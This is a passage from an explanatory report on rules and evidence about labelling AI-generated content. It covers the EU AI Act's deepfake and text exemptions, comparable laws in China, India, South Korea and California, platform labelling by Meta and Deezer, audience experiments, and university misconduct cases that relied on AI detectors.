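The guidelines also exclude messages that only machines read and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions. They exempt some technical documents too, if the documents stay within an organisation and are meant only for a limited group of its professionals.

### Deepfakes

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic depiction of a person who has never lived can count because such a person could plausibly exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

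The test is whether the content would mislead its likely audience, even if the creator didn't intend it to. A deployer has to consider who is likely to see the content, including children and older people who may be easier to fool. An advertisement showing a real car against an AI-generated landscape isn't a deepfake if it gives an accurate impression of the car, but a picture that makes a product look better than it is can be one. Removing a passer-by from the background will often be too minor to count, but in journalism a substantial change to the background may affect whether people trust the picture, and so require a label.

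The test in Article 50 applies only to AI, so someone who fakes the same picture by hand has no duty under it, although viewers would be just as misled. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks to society, and lists prominently marking deceptive pictures and recordings, however they were made, as one way to do so.

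Labelling rules are lighter for films, satire and other evidently creative works. A film with a digitally de-aged actor still has to disclose the de-aging, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

Under Section 2 of the Code of Practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories label content with a free EU icon showing the capital letters "AI", or an equivalent. The label has to be noticeable without a click, and in a video it should appear at the start, after any advertising break and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio-only deepfake begins with a short spoken disclaimer or, if the company explains it to the public, a recognisable sound. On a published text, the icon can go near the headline, and the publisher may label only the part that AI generated or altered.

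The icon must include the letters "AI", but the Code only encourages signatories to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed. A politician's real speech with one altered sentence can therefore carry the same icon as a speech that never took place. Bontcheva and colleagues say the label is meant to inform people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Many viewers may still want to know whether the content is trustworthy.

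### Public-interest text that someone has reviewed

The labelling duty for text covers writing published to inform the public on subjects such as politics, health, science, the environment or the economy. It doesn't cover novels, most advertising, private advice or a company's internal documents. A publisher is also exempt if it meets two conditions: a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Because the exemption depends on responsibility for the text, it can apply even when AI wrote every word.

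The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must at least include checking the facts. A text can also qualify for the labelling exemption if an editor has the power to change or reject it on substantive grounds and exercises that control in practice. Pressing "approve", correcting the spelling, running an automated check or merely having an editorial policy isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

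Marks and labels can therefore part company, as some examples show.

| Case | Must the provider mark the output? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a news article on a council decision, published unchecked | Yes | Yes |
| The same summary after an editor checks it and takes responsibility | Yes | No |
| AI translation of a reporter's article, published unchecked | No | Probably |
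| AI-generated fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| Ben's essay | Yes | No |
| Press photograph from which AI removed a minister | Yes | Yes, if viewers would be misled |

An AI translation can need a label because paragraph 4 has no editing exception of its own. The guidelines list an AI-supported translation that a person has checked among the texts exempted because of human review, and it would not need that exemption if translations never required a label.

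This rule is more lenient than some newspapers' own rules. If a European paper had published Druckenmiller's column and AI had written all of it, the paper would not have had to label it, provided its editors had checked the substance and accepted responsibility. The Financial Times would still have treated the column as a violation of its code, which prohibits AI in the writing process.

The labelling requirement still covers mostly text that nobody checks: websites that publish automated news, summaries that software adds to articles, and automatic alerts. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person reviewed. Nobody has measured how much of the web consists of such text. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of AI text on web pages can't be used to work this out, because software can't detect from the wording whether an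 editor read a page before it was published.

The exemption is worth having because it encourages publishers to check AI text for errors. But a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, AI wrote it and an editor checked it, or the publisher ignored the law. Unlike a regulator, the reader can't ask for records of the review. The guidelines also don't require the reviewer to be independent, so an expert who runs a website alone could apparently generate an article, check it properly and publish it without a label, and so could someone who only claims to have checked it.

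### China, India, South Korea and California

Other governments have drawn the boundary elsewhere, and two of these four laws leave text out completely.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata. They must also add a visible label to the output of services listed in an earlier regulation, including chatbots and writing tools that generate *or edit* text in imitation of a person, where the result might confuse the public. There is no express exception for correcting grammar. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. People who post AI content must declare it.

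Chinese platforms must check what users upload and sort AI content into three levels. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares it, the label says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This is better than a single label because it reflects how strong the evidence is. However, the third level can depend on detectors, so a person whose prose resembles a chatbot's could have their work publicly labelled as suspected AI content.

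India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026, effective from the 20th. The new rules apply to audio and visual material that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine, but not to text on its own. They exclude routine, good-faith editing such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and transcription, as long as it doesn't materially distort the meaning. They also exclude translation and accessibility improvements that leave the material parts unchanged. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer. India combines a deception test with an exception for edits that leave the substance intact, much as the EU does for pictures.

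South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI must indicate that its output, including text, is AI-generated. The notice rules are stricter for sounds, images and video that are hard to tell from reality, with some flexibility for artistic works. The duty falls on businesses that supply AI products or services, so a person who uses a chatbot to write something doesn't have to label it. The Act has no general exception for light editing. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

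California's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act from January to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems create, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The Act has no express exception for standard editing, but the hidden disclosure is required only for content the system created, while the visible one also covers content it altered.

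| Law | Covers text? | Express editing exception? | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marks | Yes | Yes | Substance |
| EU, labels | Some public-interest text | Minor edits to images, audio and video | Deception for deepfakes, responsibility for text |
| China | Yes | No | Contact for hidden labels, partly deception for visible ones |
| India | No | Yes | Deception, with a substance exception |
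| South Korea | Yes | No | Contact, with stricter notice for realistic media |
| California | No | No | Contact |

None of these laws uses a quantity test, such as requiring a label once AI has written half of a text. The NeurIPS organisers in effect used a quantity test when they rejected papers, but a percentage in a law would be hard to measure and easy to stay just below. Three of the laws rely at least partly on the contact test, which treats a corrected comma and a ghost-written essay alike. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the test mostly governs hidden marks or duties on AI companies, and a company that adds metadata to a file isn't accusing anyone. The mark becomes a problem when somebody else reads it as evidence of cheating.

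### Marking widely and labelling narrowly

The first argument for marking nearly everything is that providers can't know how their output will be used. When a chatbot produces a realistic picture of a flood, the company can't tell whether the user will put it in a novel or pass it off as news. A newspaper or platform can later check where the picture came from, and decide whether its audience needs a label, only if the company marked it. People who want to deceive can also exploit any exception, as the route through translation shows. And a hidden mark doesn't distract readers.

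Visible labels become less informative when they also cover lightly edited pictures, which is the basis of the argument against over-labelling. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 pictures, of which 10 show events that never happened and 400 are real photographs with light AI edits. If it labels all 410, about 2% of the labelled pictures are fabrications, and a viewer who learns to ignore the label will rarely be wrong to do so. Now suppose the law exempts light editing and the platform applies the exemption correctly nine times out of ten. It labels 50 pictures, of which 10, or 20%, are fabrications. A labelled picture is now about eight times as likely to be a fabrication, even though the platform still wrongly labels 40 real photographs. How real audiences respond is an empirical question.

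Even a well-targeted label depends on people obeying the law. If half of the fabricators leave it off, the share falls from 20% to 11%, and five invented events circulate with no label to distinguish them from real ones. Viewers who rely on labels might trust those five too much. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues that the EU rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with broader threats such as foreign interference.

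The two arguments are compatible if hidden marks are applied broadly and visible labels narrowly, which is roughly how Article 50 works. For example, a novelist's chatbot marks its output, but the novel's readers see no icon. This separation would end if every mark automatically became a label. China requires platforms to do something close to this. The EU doesn't, but the European Commission notes that marks may help the largest platforms to label AI content. A platform that put "AI" on everything with a mark would bring back the over-labelling that the exceptions were meant to prevent, especially if providers had marked minor edits as a precaution. The platform could avoid this if the marks recorded what the AI had done, but the EU Code makes that information optional for files, and free-form text has no metadata to hold it.

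## What labels and disclosures do to audiences and authors

In May 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began putting the label "Made with AI" on any picture whose hidden metadata contained an industry-standard sign of AI. Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which editing a photo with Photoshop's generative fill tool triggered the label, even if the edit changed only a "tiny speck".

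The metadata was accurate, because an AI tool had altered the picture. But Meta used it to apply a label whose wording suggested that AI had made the picture. Anyone who generated a whole scene with a tool that added no metadata could avoid the label.

In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for details. It acknowledged that minor edits with retouching tools had triggered the old label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The same photographs still got the new label. Meta addressed this two months later by moving the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited, while keeping it in view on pictures that AI had generated, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

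Instagram still displays some labels more prominently than others. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited four large platforms in August and September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*. About 60% of the AI labels they found on Instagram were directly visible, and the rest appeared only in the post's description. Instagram requires creators to label realistic AI video and audio but not still images, which it labels only if it detects a sign of AI. Meta labels images in advertisements if AI created or "significantly edited" them, for example by generating a new background.

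Critics complained in 2024 that Meta labelled too much. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, calls on the company to do more through separate rules on AI content, better detection tools and more information about where media came from.

### Deezer's narrower label

The music streaming service Deezer labels only tracks that are entirely AI-generated. It launched its own detection tool in January 2025 and, according to Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*, was the first streaming platform to label albums containing such tracks. The figures below come from WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal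 wave of AI created uploads* (2026).

| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |

Deezer said in October 2026 that the number had reached nearly 90,000. Few people listen to these tracks, which accounted for 1–3% of streams in early 2026. Many of the plays come from bots that fraudsters run to collect royalties. Deezer judged that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

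AI origin is a strong warning sign of fraud on Deezer, but most fraudulent streams are of other music. Even if AI tracks received 3% of all streams and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, they would account for only about a third of fraudulent streams. Deezer withholds royalties for plays it considers fraudulent, so an honest musician doesn't lose royalties because of an AI label alone.

A narrow category is easier to apply because Deezer doesn't have to decide how much AI help is too much. A song is clearly outside it if the singer just used AI to remove background noise. Software also tends to be better at identifying fully generated work than at grading mixtures, as the tests of EditLens on text showed. But a song with a human voice over an AI-generated backing may carry no label. The figures also depend on the accuracy of Deezer's own detector.

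### How people respond to an AI label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 news headlines to nearly 2,000 Americans. Half of the headlines were true, and half were written by ChatGPT. The researchers varied which headlines carried an AI label and asked participants either how accurate each one was or how likely they would be to share it. The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, while a label calling a headline false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label's effect was about the same for true headlines, false headlines, and human-written headlines labelled as AI-generated.

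Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human originals, so the label wasn't correcting an inflated opinion of human writing.

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what they thought the label meant. The label had no detectable effect when participants read that AI had only improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Ratings fell when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and they fell by about the same amount when the label came with no explanation. People who see a bare "AI-generated" label therefore seem to assume that AI did all the work. This is good evidence for separating AI-assisted from AI-generated content, although participants had to answer a question about the definition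 before they saw any headlines, so they paid more attention to it than someone scrolling past a small icon would.

Labels seem to have even less effect on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told participants that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written it, or named no author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, although almost everyone who saw the label believed it. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the message's effect by at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth.

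These participants had reasons to weigh, while someone judging a headline has little besides its source to consider. Most people were also unfamiliar with the policies, and the word "expert" may have made the AI seem more credible. A label that mentions only AI might do better or worse on a subject people already argue about.

Labels can also tell people why someone used AI, or warn them that content may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews experiments on both. People responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money, though they still trusted photographs more. Labels about AI origin and warnings about harm both reduced belief in misleading posts, but warnings were better at discouraging sharing. A platform that knows a post is false can therefore probably do more to limit its spread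 by labelling it false than by labelling it AI-generated.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, at low and high levels of AI involvement. According to LeeYouk's review, the detailed disclosures made readers check sources more but trust and subscribe less, although readers said they preferred detail. Checking sources is a sensible response to learning that software helped write the news, though a publisher may see these results as a failure.

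### Credibility for content without a label

When some AI content has a label, viewers may assume that content without one is genuine. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research on this "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one, even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

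Evidence is mixed on whether labelling AI content changes how people judge unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. LeeYouk describes a 2026 experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues that did find an effect with pictures. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with AI illustrations. The effect may be stronger for pictures because people treat a photograph, but not the wording of a headline, as evidence that something happened.

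The absence of a label justifies only slightly more confidence in a post. In the platform audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found by searching for terms such as "flood" and "war", and judged 43 of them, or 11%, to be deepfakes. The platforms had labelled 14 of the 43. Roughly 8% of the unlabelled posts were still deepfakes. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, in which case the share among unlabelled posts would be higher.

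The platforms also missed content that should have been easy to identify. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 pictures and videos from ten AI tools, 15 of which carried machine-readable signs of AI. The four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%): Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

Without a label, people may also give humans credit for AI's work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to attribute the art they liked to humans, whether a person or an AI had made it. Its data don't show whether people liked a work because they thought a person had made it, or the other way round.

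### The cost of admitting AI use

A disclosure also affects what people think of the author. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. According to Schilke and Reimann, the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

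Trust also fell when people used gentler wording, saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed the result. This seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's finding that a label did no harm if AI had only improved the style, but their participants judged whether a headline was true, while Schilke and Reimann's judged a person. Proofreading doesn't make a claim less likely to be true, but readers may think the author put in less effort. If Ana discloses that a chatbot corrected her English, readers may believe her argument as much as before and still think less of her.

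Concealing AI use is riskier, because trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed it. Whether honesty pays therefore depends on the chance of discovery. If disclosing costs an author d in lost trust, and exposure costs x and happens with probability q, then silence costs less on average whenever

q < d / x

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in an author by 16 points, and being caught concealing it lowers trust twice as much. An author who cares only about reputation does better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. If being caught lowers trust four times as much as disclosing, the threshold falls to 25%. An author who conceals AI use usually avoids the loss of trust that comes with every disclosure.

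Disclosures give readers a distorted picture of AI use. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to say nothing, so disclosures will tend to come from conscientious people who used AI lightly. Almost all the declarations Saad and Ting found in astronomy papers were for language editing. Yet readers who see only the word "AI" tend to assume full automation, so they may penalise an author who used a chatbot for grammar as if the chatbot had written the paper.

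LeeYouk reports that one creator used generative fill to fit magazine images to a layout but didn't disclose it, fearing that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Another creator described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours in an animation. These are individual accounts, but the concern is reasonable given what the experiments found.

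Compliance figures are consistent with weak incentives to disclose. Creators had added only about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had added the rest. Of the 43 deepfakes from the searches on sensitive topics, only one had a caption that mentioned AI. These figures don't show how many people broke a rule, because X doesn't require creators to label AI content, Instagram's requirement leaves out still images, and the EU's labelling duty doesn't cover private individuals.

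### A penalty in real admissions decisions

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which participants have little at stake. The admissions study by Isley and colleagues covers real decisions on 7,462 applications. GPTZero's flags in the first three years are almost certainly false positives, since those essays predate widespread use of ChatGPT.

| Year of application | Essays flagged as AI-written | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
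|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2022 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| 2024 | 21.9% | 45.1% |
| 2025 | 29.4% | 56.1% |

The researchers found no evidence that the detector wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. They couldn't measure how much AI writing it missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

Isley and colleagues estimated a penalty of 1.5 percentage points per AI-written essay after adjusting a 7.7-point gap for grades, test scores, work experience and other characteristics. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 AI-written essays on average, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points. AI also appears to have improved the essays, especially their grammar, style and clarity, which would have hidden part of the penalty. Comparing essays of similar quality raises the estimate to 2.6 points per essay, or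 about 6 points per applicant. A weakness of this comparison is that AI itself changed the quality of the essays.

The study can't prove that AI use caused the lower admission rate. For example, applicants who were less interested in the programme might have been more likely to use AI and less convincing in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also don't show what would happen where AI is allowed, because the programme banned it. They don't show how much disclosing AI use would hurt an applicant's chances either, because applicants had to declare that they had not used it.

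The test of admissions officers' hunches suggests how a penalty could arise. The more strongly officers suspected AI, the lower they rated an essay, even after the researchers adjusted for its quality. Whether GPTZero had attributed the essay to AI made no detectable difference to the rating. If officers judge real applications in the same way, they will penalize applicants whose unaided prose sounds like a chatbot's but not those who disguise AI text well. This evidence is also limited, since it comes from 460 ratings and one officer gave nearly every essay the same score for suspected AI use.

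### Why disclose anyway

Audiences want to be told about AI use, but many say they trust a story less when they are. In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, an organisation that helps journalists earn trust, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose AI use. WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) reports that when newsrooms did so in a later study, 42% of the people surveyed said they were less likely to trust the story. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* argues that journalists should disclose it anyway, because their ethics require openness and hiding AI use could damage trust more.

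These responses are compatible, because people may want to know about AI use so that they can trust a work less. Sometimes they should, as when a reader learns that nobody checked an AI-written health article. The penalty is unfair when readers treat Ana's corrected grammar like Ben's essay. A more specific disclosure could partly prevent this.

The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. If this holds more widely, disclosure will reduce trust less once nearly everyone uses AI. Habits can change quickly, as the sudden rise in AI acknowledgements in mathematics papers shows.

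Some people still have to disclose AI use before doing so becomes normal, and they face the largest penalty. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), by Schilke and Reimann, suggests that organisations could require disclosure from everyone or build a culture that accepts AI use. A requirement alone wouldn't remove the penalty, since trust fell in their experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They think strict enforcement, for example with AI detectors, could make people comply for fear of exposure. But a detector that flags polished prose and misses disguised AI text would mostly expose people like Ana. An organisation can reduce her risk more directly by stating which uses it accepts and promising not to mark anyone down for declaring them.

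## Universities: accusations, evidence and assessment

A university has to show that a student broke a rule before punishing them for misusing AI, but it is up to the student to show that they learned enough to pass the course. Lecturers used to rely on the finished essay for both decisions. Now that a chatbot can write one, universities are arguing about what else counts as evidence and whether to keep setting unsupervised essays.

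### From a flag to a finding

A misconduct case often starts when Turnitin gives an essay a high AI score, or when a lecturer notices something odd, such as a reference that does not exist. The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, covers what should happen next.

The university should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and hand over all its evidence, including any detector report. It may then hold a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. The OIA also wants universities to let students explain how they prepared the work, and suggests asking for notes and drafts. A panel or an official then decides whether misconduct is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities), and the university has to prove its case. After a finding of misconduct,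 the university should give its reasons and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. The student can appeal within the university and then go to the OIA or, in some cases, to court.

Many cases end much earlier. For a first or minor offence, many universities teach the student about the rules instead of imposing a penalty. The OIA considers this good practice and thinks it may be one reason it receives few complaints about AI.

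### Is a score evidence?

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that universities should not use AI detectors at all, mainly because nobody can verify a score. Unlike a plagiarism report, a score gives the student and the panel no source to look up. Developers can measure error rates on texts whose origin they know, but the panel doesn't know the origin of the disputed essay.

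Bassett and colleagues also reject most of the ways staff try to confirm a detector's score. A lecturer who searches a flagged essay for words like "delve" is repeating the detector's reasoning, and will tend to notice whatever fits the suspicion. Other detectors may have the same faults. A change in style may mean that the student has improved, and a student may confess because they feel under pressure. Bassett and colleagues make an exception for invented references, because submitting them is misconduct regardless of who or what invented them.

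They conclude that no combination of scores, stylistic signs, missing drafts and pressured confessions can make misconduct more likely than not. This goes too far, because weak signs can add up as long as they don't all have the same cause. Suppose a detector flags an essay, the student has no drafts, and the style is nothing like that of an essay they wrote under supervision a week earlier. Each of these has an innocent explanation, but if the student is honest, all three explanations have to be true.

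Their argument from base rates is also weaker than it looks. They say that nobody can calculate how likely a flag is to be right without knowing what share of essays AI wrote. But in their own example, a flag is 91% likely to be right if AI wrote a tenth of the essays and 97.5% likely if it wrote three tenths. A rough estimate of the share would therefore be enough to say that AI was probably involved, though not that the student broke a rule.

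Bassett and colleagues worry that detectors' published error rates come from old essays, while today's students may have picked up chatbots' writing habits from reading so much AI text. A university could measure its detector's error rate on essays that current students write under supervision. That would give it a more accurate estimate for the group, but a panel still couldn't tell whether the detector was wrong about a particular essay.

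Turnitin claims less for its scores than some of its customers do. Aformeziem reports in *Catching the wrong students* that the company's chief product officer has said scores are probabilistic and should not be the sole basis for misconduct proceedings. In *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the law firm Steptoe advises American universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. Even Bassett and colleagues list detector results among "flags that may warrant further investigation".

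Turnitin's view is stronger for deciding which students to talk to, provided that the detector rarely flags permitted work and the lecturer hasn't already made up their mind. Bassett and colleagues have the better case at a hearing, because the panel can't find out why the detector gave its score, the student can't rebut the score, and the score doesn't show whether the AI use was allowed.

In practice, a conversation can quickly become an accusation. Bassett and colleagues cite Geneva College in the United States, which tells staff to investigate any paper with a Turnitin AI score of 25% or more and to run it through other detectors for confirmation. A student called in under such a policy may feel obliged to prove their innocence from the start, whatever the formal burden of proof.

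### Newby and Yang

Orion Newby's case shows that a university can find a student guilty of misconduct on little more than an AI detector's flag. This account comes from the 2026 ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* by the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a New York trial court. Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero, met him on 20 November and reported him the same day for using generative AI. In the report, Oelze cited a Turnitin score of 100% and wrote that Newby had denied using AI to produce the essay but had mentioned using Grammarly.

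Newby objected in writing and included results his parents had obtained from two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He encouraged Newby to contest it. Newby appealed, and the same integrity officer rejected the appeal two days later.

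In January 2026 the court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline can ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Justice Randy Sue Marber found that Oelze's email undermined the accusation and left the finding without a valid basis. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his detector results, and let the same person decide both the case and the appeal.

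The court did not find that Orion Newby was innocent of using AI to cheat, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that it did. The court also did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, or whether a university may punish a student based on a detector score. It apparently regarded detector results as relevant evidence, because it faulted Adelphi for failing to consider the two results in Newby's favour.

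Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, which few students could afford. The penalty was only a workshop, but she feared a second accusation could lead to expulsion.

The University of Minnesota has won a comparable dispute. Haishan Yang, a student on his second PhD, took a preliminary exam from Morocco in 2024. Students had eight hours to write three essays, and TechSpot reports that they could use notes and books but not AI. The university expelled Yang for using AI, which he denies. According to Steptoe, the professor became suspicious because the answers didn't match Yang's earlier writing and contained ideas the class hadn't covered. However, *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion piece in Minding the Campus, says the hearing relied heavily on the AI detector GPTZero.

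A federal judge dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025. The university had given him detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. The judge saw no evidence that the decision lacked a rational basis, as Mealey's reported in *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025). The Minnesota Court of Appeals has also upheld the expulsion, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

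Both sets of judges mainly examined how the university reached its decision, and neither tried to establish who wrote the work. Bassett and colleagues list a difference from earlier writing among the kinds of evidence that can't prove misconduct, yet the decision against Yang stood. A university with weak evidence may therefore do better in court than one with stronger evidence if its procedure was more careful.

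### The ombudsman's cases

The OIA looks more closely at whether a university weighed the evidence properly. In July 2025 it published anonymous summaries of several complaints under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. One came from an autistic student whose university had compared a suspect essay with the student's other work but had not shared all the evidence it relied on. The panel had also not properly considered the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

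Interviews can go wrong as well. In another complaint the OIA upheld, Turnitin had flagged an international student's coursework, and the university relied entirely on a viva in which the student showed a poor grasp of the work. The student said they had forgotten some of the material because so much time had passed since submission. The university had not shown them the evidence beforehand or asked how they had done the work, and it never properly addressed their explanation that they had used Grammarly and thought it was allowed.

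A third university recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found from the transcript that the student had talked about looking up synonyms on Google. The university had also failed to consider whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for a second-language writer. The complaint succeeded only in part, because there was good evidence for a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

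Even apparently fabricated references may need further investigation. One postgraduate said they had mixed up their citations, and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university relied heavily on the false references but did not explain why it found the student's evidence unpersuasive. It agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised this.

The OIA sided with the university in a case that didn't depend on a detector. A student told examiners during a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation, but hadn't disclosed this on a form that asked about AI use. The university considered the student's draft notes and responses and gave the dissertation zero, under a policy that clearly treated failing to acknowledge AI as misconduct. The student complained that they got no credit for their honesty in the viva, but the OIA found the penalty proportionate. Once a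 student has admitted using AI, a missing declaration is much easier to prove than the amount of AI text in a dissertation.

### Switching detectors off

Several universities have stopped using AI detectors. According to Aformeziem, Vanderbilt stopped in 2023, UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Waterloo's reasons were that the tool was unreliable and might lead to wrongful accusations. Goldbach (2026) notes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve detectors for use and calls them "highly unreliable".

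Aformeziem says British universities have not followed. Bassett and colleagues say supporters of detectors often defend them as a deterrent. Aformeziem suspects money matters more, since take-home essays are cheap to run at scale and a detector seems to let a university keep them.

Switching off the detector protects students from its false flags, but the university still doesn't know who did the work. Lecturers will have their own suspicions, and the experiment by Russell and colleagues suggests that those who rarely use chatbots will often be wrong.

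### When honest and accurate AI work still fails

Even if Ben discloses that a chatbot wrote his essay and every sentence in it is true, the university doesn't know what he can do himself, and he has skipped the learning that the essay was meant to prompt. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, calls this problem "cognitive offloading" in *Making AI work for students* (2026). It means using AI to replace reading, research or problem-solving, and so avoiding the struggle that builds knowledge and skill. The regulator also describes uses that help people learn, such as explaining a difficult concept or generating practice questions. A student can use the same software in both ways while working on the same essay. In HEPI's survey, one student said, "I'm not using my brain at all," while another said AI had freed them to concentrate on critical analysis.

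The regulator carried out the research with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, between June and September 2026. They heard from 244 staff and 91 students at at least 127 institutions, according to Goldbach. They found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge or skills the assessments are meant to test. Detectors don't identify AI use reliably, and universities usually can't tell for certain whether a student followed the AI policy. Students are often unsure what the policy allows.

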